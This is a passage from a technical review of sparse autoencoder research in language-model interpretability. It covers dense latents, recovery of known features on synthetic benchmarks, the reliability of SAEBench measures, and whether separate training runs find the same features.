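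Suppose the algorithm considers only positive dot products and is given f₁ + f₂ in the plane. It first takes 0.5f₁, then 0.75f₂, then another 0.375f₁. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.75, then 0.19, then 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the single-pass encoder, and the coefficients approach (1, 1, 0). However, this encoder is slower than the single-pass one and less like anything the network does in one layer, which Bricken and colleagues wanted to avoid.

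### Are there few features or many?

An SAE can return a dictionary of any size, so a large dictionary is not evidence of many features. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the creators of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, that many of its latents probably overlap. Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs contained information that smaller ones had missed, even in a layer with only 768 dimensions. This supports the view that there are many features, although some of the extra latents may be combinations of simpler ones.

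In 2023, Hänni and colleagues proposed several experiments to test whether a network has few features or many. One is to retrain the weights on either side of a layer, keeping the rest of the network fixed, and check which methods find the same features again. If SVD finds them and SAEs don't, that would favour the view that there are few features. But two SAEs can find different features even when they are trained on the same activations, so a failure to find the same features might be due more to the SAEs than to the network.

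Another experiment trains pairs of models, one of which sets all but the largest few activations in a layer to zero. If this filter forces features to line up with neurons, the two models should perform equally well only when there are no more features than neurons. Results from Bricken and colleagues cast doubt on whether the filter does force this alignment. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and single neurons still responded to several features.

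Gurnee and co-workers found more direct evidence for superposition, in a study that Shi and colleagues describe. In the early layers of language models, some neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of just three such neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. A network might store many phrases in few neurons this way. However, the researchers didn't try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

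### Latents that are active all the time

Superposition depends on features being sparse. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that the median latent in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 was active on 0.43% of tokens. But SAEs also contain dense latents, which Sun and colleagues define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. These are a problem for the idea that every feature is sparse.

To test whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training, Sun and colleagues took an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and removed that subspace from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. Training for longer didn't get rid of dense latents. These results are good evidence that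 something in the activations themselves is dense.

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, which suggests that the network uses both positive and negative values along these lines.

Sun and colleagues could explain some of these latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in". Near the end of the network, some raise or lower the probability of every next token that begins with a certain letter, and others affect how confident the prediction is. A model needs information like this for almost every token, so it makes sense that these latents are dense.

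Some pairs in the middle layers seem to change their meaning from text to text. One pair separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one side of a pair and had another model judge which side the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the comparison used examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when it used examples from other texts. This suggests that the direction works like a reusable slot for the current topic, in which case a single label can't describe the feature. But the direction might instead have a fixed meaning that is too abstract to recognise.

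*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* explains fewer than half of the dense latents and suggests that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the dense latents that represent real features may not point along the directions the network uses, because sparsity does little to separate features that are usually active together. Consistent with this, the paper found that SAEs with different random starts agreed on the subspace the dense latents span but not on the individual latents.

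Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, are more sceptical about how useful these latents are. They argue that interpretability scores, which are usually averaged over randomly chosen latents, hide frequent latents that are hard to interpret. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, and that 50 of its latents are each active on 30% of tokens. Those 50 make up only 0.3% of the dictionary, but they account for an average of 15 of the 50 latents active on each token. Even if none of them were interpretable, they would barely affect the average score. Smith and colleagues therefore explored weighting each latent by how often it is active.

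### Dictionaries with a dense part

Hänni and colleagues also suggested that activations might contain both a few dense features and many sparse ones. They proposed training an autoencoder in which some units, fewer than d, have no L1 penalty. These units could capture the dense features, leaving the others to represent the sparse ones. They would then test whether the result was easier to interpret than a fully dense or fully sparse decomposition.

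*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* uses a very similar method, adding a small linear path alongside a BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAE. The path carries a fixed number of dimensions and has no sparsity constraint. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a path with 24 dimensions removed up to 84% of the dense latents. At the same level of sparsity, it also improved results on two tests of how well a few latents capture a given concept.

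The dense part consisted mainly of the top principal components and the outlier coordinates. Removing it multiplied the prediction loss by 7.5, whereas removing the top 24 principal components, which cover almost the same subspace, multiplied it by 2.8. The increase in loss doesn't show that each of the 24 dimensions is a meaningful feature, because the outlier coordinates seem to be a side effect of the Adam optimiser, and a network can come to depend on such a side effect during training.

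*Priors in Time* (2025) splits an activation vector differently, into a part that is predictable from the preceding text and a part that is new at the current token.

On current evidence, a layer probably has a small dense part and a much larger sparse part. SAEs suit the sparse part. Adding a linear path to an SAE separates out the dense part but doesn't split it into features. That would need a method suited to a small number of features, such as ICA.

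## Do the methods recover features that are known in advance?

Researchers can test recovery directly on artificial activations. They choose the feature directions themselves, add them up with sparse random coefficients, and fit a dictionary to the resulting vectors. The method never sees the chosen directions. Afterwards, the researchers take each true feature f_i and look for the closest direction d_j in the fitted dictionary:

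recovery of f_i = the largest cosine similarity between f_i and any d_j

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the dictionary contains the feature's direction exactly. Even a random dictionary scores well above zero, because each true feature is scored by its best match among many directions. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Researchers therefore often count a feature as recovered only if its best match exceeds a cutoff such as 0.8.

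### The first toy experiment

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran this test in 2022, when they proposed using SAEs. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five features active in each vector. A simple SAE with an L1 penalty recovered almost all of the directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, because training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, and other directions might have done just as well on both. The SAE still worked when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. Others soon reproduced the result, as *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* describes.

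The method performed poorly on a small language model. The researchers had no true features to compare with, so they compared dictionaries of different sizes with each other. The average best match never exceeded about 0.4.

### Thirty-two features per dimension

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the test much harder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Earlier tests had typically used about two features per dimension, while real SAEs often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They therefore used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, with an average of 20 active in each vector. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the true number of features and the average number active.

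In one dataset, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common features appeared in about 6% of vectors and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The table shows the share of features that each type of SAE recovered.

| SAE | Equal frequencies | Uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

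With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance. With uneven frequencies, all four explained about 71%, so the variance explained did not show that TopK had found several times as many features as the others.

TopK's success is surprising because the true number of active features varied from vector to vector, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and TopK, unlike BatchTopK, can't adjust to this variation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's rigid limit gives training less freedom to settle on a different dictionary, but this is speculative.

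The features recovered in the uneven dataset were almost all common ones. The low percentages look less bad given that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE that misses the rest loses very little reconstruction accuracy, so training does little to make it learn them. But a researcher may be looking for one of these rare features.

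### Was the test too hard?

As we saw earlier, on the order of s log(k/s) dimensions are enough to recover the coefficients of k known features when at most s are active. Here s is 20 and k is 3,200, so s ln(k/s) is about 101, and the space has 100 dimensions. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so this doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, but the test is near the limit. The 2022 experiment was far from the limit, since the same formula gives about 23 and the space had 256 dimensions.

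The space is so crowded that even a perfect dictionary wouldn't let a simple encoder identify which features are present. Suppose that the encoder has all the true directions and reads each feature with a dot product, and that every active coefficient is 1. The readings of inactive features then vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 1.3% of the 3,180 inactive features, or about 40, have readings above 1, as do only about half of the 20 active features.

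This may be why TopK explained only 71% of the variance in the uneven dataset, even though it had found the directions behind most of the activity. The true directions and coefficients together would have explained 100%.

Finding the directions differs from finding the coefficients because a method can combine evidence from millions of vectors to find a direction. TopK found 99.9% of the directions in the equal-frequency data, so that data contained enough information to find nearly all of them, and the other three SAEs failed at something possible. No method found even half of the features in the uneven dataset, so we can't tell whether finding the rest was possible. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since their features were independent and real ones aren't. That is true if everything else stays the same, but a real layer might be much less crowded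 than their artificial one.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active, so s ln(k/s) is about 210, well below the number of dimensions. The artificial vectors have about the same average length as activation vectors from Pythia-160M.

The features also depend on each other in several ways:

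- 10,880 of them form 128 trees. Each feature in the top three levels of a tree has four children, which can be active only when it is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".
- Two children of the same parent are never active together, and a child's coefficient tends to be larger when its parent's is.
- Weak random correlations make some features appear together more often than chance would predict.
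- The most common features have a 40% chance of being active, and the rarest have a 0.05% chance.

The standard test gives each SAE only 4,096 latents, so it can match at most a quarter of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they believe SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

One measure of recovery pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. A second measure, the F1 score, tests whether a latent is active at the right times. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present), and is high only when both are high.

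Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the vectors poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK ranked in the middle with similar scores. Raising an SAE's L0 increased recall but lowered precision, so no setting gave a nearly perfect F1.

The activations did contain the information needed to detect the features. The researchers trained a classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features, using labels that showed when the feature was active. These classifiers were linear, like an SAE's encoder before its activation rule, and their average F1 was 0.974.

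Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, did the opposite of Matryoshka SAEs, explaining the most variance but scoring poorly on recovery and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions. More overlap lowered the explained variance of every other type of SAE but raised it for matching pursuit SAEs, whose recovery and F1 got worse.

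Matching pursuit can always find a direction that partly fits what remains of the vector, and this is easier when there are many directions relative to the number of dimensions. Even if the remainder were pure noise, the best of 4,096 random directions would account for about 5% of its squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Repeating this step 25 times can improve the reconstruction a lot without identifying any features. Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful algorithm might find features that the network can't use. These results suggest a simpler problem, which is that the algorithm might use directions for features that aren't present.

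The general pattern held when the researchers changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees, but not when they made the coefficients vary widely in size. In that case the old L1 penalty gave the best recovery, and they couldn't explain why.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried SynthSAEBench, with the SAE settings from their own experiment, and Matryoshka fell from first place to last. At an L0 of 20, the average best match was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The two teams trained their SAEs differently. They also scored recovery differently, since an average of best matches allows several true features to share one latent. In these results, the SAEs that explained more variance also recovered features better. It therefore seems too strong to say that reconstruction is unrelated to recovery, or that any one type of SAE recovers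 features best.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a best case because it satisfies the linear representation hypothesis exactly. They argue that if SAEs fail here, we can't blame the hypothesis, and we shouldn't expect SAEs to succeed on language models. The first conclusion is sound, but the second follows only if real features are at least as hard to separate as artificial ones. The benchmark's directions are nearly random, whereas training can shape a real network's directions and might, for example, reduce interference between features that often occur together. The researchers acknowledge that they had to guess how many features a real network has and how strongly those features are correlated.

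### Which benchmark scores track recovery?

On real language models, researchers can't measure recovery, so they use indirect tests. The standard collection of these is SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined its main measures of quality:

- **Sparse probing** picks the few latents most closely related to a concept, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a classifier on them. A newer version uses 113 datasets instead of five.
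- **Automated interpretability** measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it.
- **Causal editing** (RAVEL) uses latents to change one fact that the model associates with something, such as a city's country, while leaving others alone, such as its language.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender. It removes the latents most closely related to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.
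- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the latents related to one class, such as one profession, and checks whether this harms only the classifier for that class.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether artificial versions of these tests ranked the SAEs in the same order as how well they recovered the known features. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. He could not include automated interpretability or causal editing because they need real text and a real model.

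Sparse probing scores correlated reasonably well with recovery of the features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. The correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But the scores didn't distinguish good SAEs from better ones. In one version of the test, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

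Targeted probe perturbation scores had a correlation of about zero with SAE quality at the usual setting, which removes ten latents. Spurious correlation removal scores had a correlation of 0.65 with SAE quality when the method removed ten latents. When it removed 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

Chanin also built a perfect SAE as a control, using 4,096 of the true directions and their exact coefficients. Even at the usual setting, this SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal, so that test can't be used to determine which dictionary is correct.

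The two removal tests also failed on real activations. With 500 latents removed, scores fell over the course of training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, as though training made the SAEs worse. Other tests did not separate similar SAEs reliably. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and for most scores the differences between variants were too small to distinguish from chance. On several tests, a different variant scored highest in each of the three rounds of training.

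In another control, he took a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its dictionary, so that each latent was active on the same text as before but had a different latent's direction. He also made an SAE with random weights and the same L0.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, newer version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
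| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling had no effect on probing or interpretability scores, because these tests depend only on when a latent is active, not on its direction. Sparse probing can still track how well normally trained SAEs recover the known features, since an SAE that has learned good directions tends to activate its latents on the right inputs. But a high score on either test is not direct evidence that any direction is right.

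### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can score on real activations if it isn't allowed to learn properly. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
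- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that read the activation vector stay random, and the SAE learns only its thresholds and its directions.

In the headline results, these restricted SAEs roughly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs are more mixed.

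| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best probing score and the best causal editing score come from different restricted SAEs, and none of them matches the trained SAE on everything. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions weren't completely arbitrary. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 causal editing comparisons.

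Chanin's shuffling experiment explains some of the close results. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on the encoder, which still learns when the decoder is frozen. Good scores on these tests are therefore little evidence of whether trained decoder directions are meaningful. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a more relevant comparison, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Causal editing does depend on the decoder directions, and completely freezing them reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.55.

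The soft-frozen decoder is harder to dismiss because it did as well as the trained SAE at causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of it being able to reach any given feature is less than one in 10³¹⁵, and conclude that it must be combining nearly random directions efficiently. They also found that an ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved, and 0.86 by the end.

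But a direction can stay close to its random start and still learn a lot. Suppose the starting direction r is perpendicular to a true feature f. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it. Its cosine similarity with f is 0.6, which is a very strong match, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore contain a noisy version of the feature, though not the exact one. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the highest cosine similarity with f that a direction could reach in this way fell to about 0.31, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

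The experiment shows that an SAE can pass these tests even when all its directions are well away from any exact feature, so good scores don't show that an SAE has found the right directions. This doesn't mean that fully trained SAEs have the wrong directions too, because a test that can't detect correct features can't detect incorrect ones either. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves.

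On real activations, restricted TopK SAEs also scored close to the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success on artificial data came from the simplified setup. But this conclusion relies on the same scores that they had shown to be unreliable guides to recovery. TopK might recover more features than other SAEs in a real model even if its scores are no higher.

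### Board games

Networks trained to predict moves in chess or Othello offer a test between artificial vectors and ordinary language models, because their activations are real and researchers know the board position at every move. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen and co-workers trained SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer of a chess model and an Othello model. Linear probes could already read many properties of the board accurately at that layer, so the information was present in a form that an SAE might find.

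Researchers turned the chessboard into a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether there is a white knight on f3. There are 768 such properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares (*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, 2025). One score, coverage, takes the F1 score of the latent that best predicts each property and averages these scores over all the properties. It equals 1 if every property has a latent that predicts it perfectly. The other score, board reconstruction, measures how well the full position can be recovered from all the latents together.

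It isn't clear how well these scores separate good methods from bad ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant differences on the chess model between Matryoshka, standard, gated and TopK SAEs with an L0 of up to 150, although Matryoshka SAEs did somewhat worse above that. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compared eight types of dictionary on an Othello model, all with an L0 close to 219, and found F1 scores for board reconstruction ranging from 0.464 to 0.938. The two papers used different games, dictionaries and levels of sparsity, so each result could be right for its own setting.

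Othello is also an unusual test of sparse methods. Each of the 64 squares is in one of three states, which gives 192 properties. In any position, exactly 64 of them are true, so a dictionary with one latent for each property would need 64 active latents. The properties are far from independent, because each square can be in only one state. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties are true at once, which fits the sparsity assumption better.

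People chose these properties, and the network may represent the board differently. If it represented "my piece" and "the opponent's piece" instead of "black" and "white", a dictionary that perfectly matched the network would score badly on a list of black and white pieces. A high score shows that the dictionary contains the variables on the list, but the network may also represent threats, plans or other things that nobody thought to include. Board games therefore give us a partial answer key, and we have to check separately that the network uses the variables on it.

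## Do separate runs find the same features?

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, not even a partial one like the board position provides for a chess model. But they can train the same kind of SAE twice and compare the features each run finds. A method that reliably found the true features would find them every time, so agreement between runs is necessary for correctness. It isn't sufficient, because a method can also make the same mistake every time.

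### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so researchers have to match up the latents of two SAEs before comparing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) pairs the latents one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several latents share the same one.

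Suppose one SAE has separate directions for "cat" and "kitten", and the other has a single direction halfway between them. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both directions with the single one, but one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with it. Such cases seem to be rare, since both teams found that the two rules gave nearly the same results.

Both teams counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of up to 46 degrees. Random directions would almost never meet this cutoff. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.14. But the cutoff is loose, because two directions can both match a third and be perpendicular to each other.

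### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They matched latents between SAEs twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

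In a comparison of nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would understand.

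Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated a reappearance rate, which is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match. This rate averaged about 0.75. Roughly half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 8% to 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

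An average rate of 0.75 means that two of these SAEs typically share about 75% of their features, so we can compare this figure with the 30% for Llama.

| | Llama SAEs | GPT-2 SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | MLP block | Residual stream |
| Latents | 131,072 | 16,384 |
| What has to match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Share of features in common | 30% | 75% |

The stricter rule explains some of the gap, since requiring the encoder weights to match can only lower the count. Size probably matters too. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the number of latents, larger Pythia SAEs overlapped less. Peng and colleagues found the same when they retrained three SAEs on text embeddings with new seeds. With 512 latents, 92% of the directions had a match, compared with 87% for 4,096 latents and 54% for 32,768. The largest SAE also had twice as many active latents, which Paulo and Belrose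 found reduces overlap. The kind of activation probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on MLP blocks overlapped more than those trained on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

But larger SAEs aren't always less consistent across runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of stable features in GPT-2 hardly changed in layer 7 and rose from 34% to 39% in layer 4. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it fell from 51% to 32%. The 30% and 75% figures therefore don't apply to SAEs in general.

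In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the latents still scored well on automated interpretability, but few reappeared in runs with a different seed. Comparing runs can therefore reveal a failure that doesn't show up in interpretability scores.

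### Unstable features in stable subspaces

The unstable features in GPT-2 were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Many unstable features responded to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable features more often responded to phrases such as "so as to". GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy from descriptions of the features alone.

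Unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured the effect on explained variance and on GPT-2's predictions. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Given the average frequencies above, this removed about 1.6 times as many activations, but it did much less damage than removing the stable features.

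The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but as a group they occupied a similar part of the activation space. The researchers used SVD to find the subspace that best captured the unstable directions of one SAE, and this subspace also captured those of other SAEs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on the others.

An artificial example shows how separate runs can find different features. The researchers created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, and summed eight features to make each activation vector. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 features almost every time. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were more alike than expected by chance. Many sets of directions in a plane can rebuild the same vectors,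 so each run can learn a different set. The restricted isometry property rules out crowding so many features into one plane.

The data still contained information about the 20 individual features. The researchers took inputs with just one active unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the original latents were, but this method required knowing that there were 20 features.

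The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker, because the shared subspace has far more dimensions than a plane. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Even a random subspace of 475 dimensions would capture about 62% of the squared length of a typical direction. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature results from a crowded subspace. But Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in the dense latents they studied, where different runs found the same subspace but different individual latents.

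### Different dictionary sizes

Leask and colleagues based their case against canonical units partly on stitching, their term for moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one.

In one comparison of two SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents had no close match among the smaller one's 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. The smaller SAE had no good way to represent the phrase, so its reconstruction error rose more when this latent was active, by 0.59 compared with 0.29 in the larger SAE.

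The remaining latents resembled ones in the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in as groups, removing their counterparts. They added the new latents first and then swapped the groups, which converted the SAE with 768 latents into the one with 1,536. They repeated this process up to 12,288 latents. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average. Adding latents raised L0, and swapping groups usually lowered it. The larger SAEs therefore contained new information and also divided the old information differently.

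Some latents in the larger SAE were similar to several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that the larger SAE's latents were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. For example, it split a latent for rugby into parts that included sports activities, words starting with "R" and references to Ireland.

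The researchers tested whether such parts made sense by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick the right latent from five options. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the parts with those latents and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked almost as well.

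But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the rugby latent may combine broader features with something of its own that the meta-SAE missed. The experiment shows that large SAEs reuse broad directions, but it doesn't show that their latents consist only of those directions.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues argue that separate runs disagree because SAEs are too small to represent all the true features and recover the most common ones first. They support this with a theorem.

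Suppose there are M true features, numbered from most to least common, and let p_i be the probability that feature i is active in a given input. For a dictionary of m directions, define the tail

T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M

This is the combined frequency of all the features that wouldn't fit even if the dictionary held the m most common ones. The theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, guarantees that the dictionary recovers every feature for which

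p_i ≥ C·T(m)

A true direction is recovered if one of the dictionary's directions is close to it and has a coefficient that is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant C depends on how close they have to be, but not on m or M.

The theorem requires that the activation vectors be exact sums of a fixed number of features and that the dictionary be allowed to use the same number. The dictionary's error must be within a constant factor of the best possible. Whenever one feature is active, every other feature must have some minimum chance of being absent, and the coefficients must vary over their whole range. Both dictionaries must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry inequality.

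The proof begins with the dictionary that contains the m most common features. This dictionary has errors only on inputs that contain a missing feature, so its average error is at most a constant times T(m). The learned dictionary's average error must be nearly as low. If a feature is much more common than the tail, the learned dictionary must therefore accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain it. The subspaces the dictionary uses for those inputs then have to line up with the true ones, and these subspaces intersect along the feature's direction.

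The guarantee covers only a small part of a dictionary. If p_i is proportional to 1/i², the tail is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem covers about the first √(m/C) features. Even if C were as low as 1, this would be 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 for one of 131,072. If p_i were proportional to 1/i and the dictionary had room for a tenth of the features, the theorem would guarantee none. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations, so they suspect a stronger guarantee holds.

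### Testing the first two predictions

The theory makes three predictions. The first is that many features in a small SAE should persist in all larger ones, because T(m) shrinks as the dictionary grows, so any feature that meets the condition at one size also meets it at every larger size. The second is that SAEs trained on different datasets should share the features that are common in both datasets. The third concerns nested concepts.

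Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on embeddings of about 90 million texts from two models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE. Comparing latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

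The share that persisted was lower at other sizes. It was 59% for Gemini and 51% for Nemotron with 512 latents, and 49% and 39% with 32,768, even though the SAEs with 32,768 latents had only two larger SAEs to match. The number of persistent directions still grew with SAE size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini. More common features were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At the three largest sizes tested, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

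To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five datasets, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. PCA directions for the same datasets matched in at most 15% of cases, and typically in about 1%.

This shows that similar data don't automatically produce similar directions, but PCA is a weak baseline because a slight change in the data can rotate two principal components that have nearly equal variances. Some of the datasets also overlapped, which would tend to increase agreement. But the seeds differed too, and a new seed alone can change a large share of an SAE's directions, so the 26% to 59% may understate how many features the datasets have in common.

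### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Leask and colleagues looked for latents in a larger SAE that were missing from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues looked for latents in a smaller SAE that survived in larger ones. Both kinds of latent can be common, because even if all 768 latents of a small SAE survived in one with 1,536, the larger SAE would have another 768 that could represent something else.

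Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, meaning that a smaller share of their latents match. The recovery principle predicts that the number of recovered features will grow, which can happen even as the share falls. In Peng and colleagues' test with new seeds, the share fell from 92% to 54% as the SAEs grew from 512 to 32,768 latents, but the number of matches rose from 470 to 17,856.

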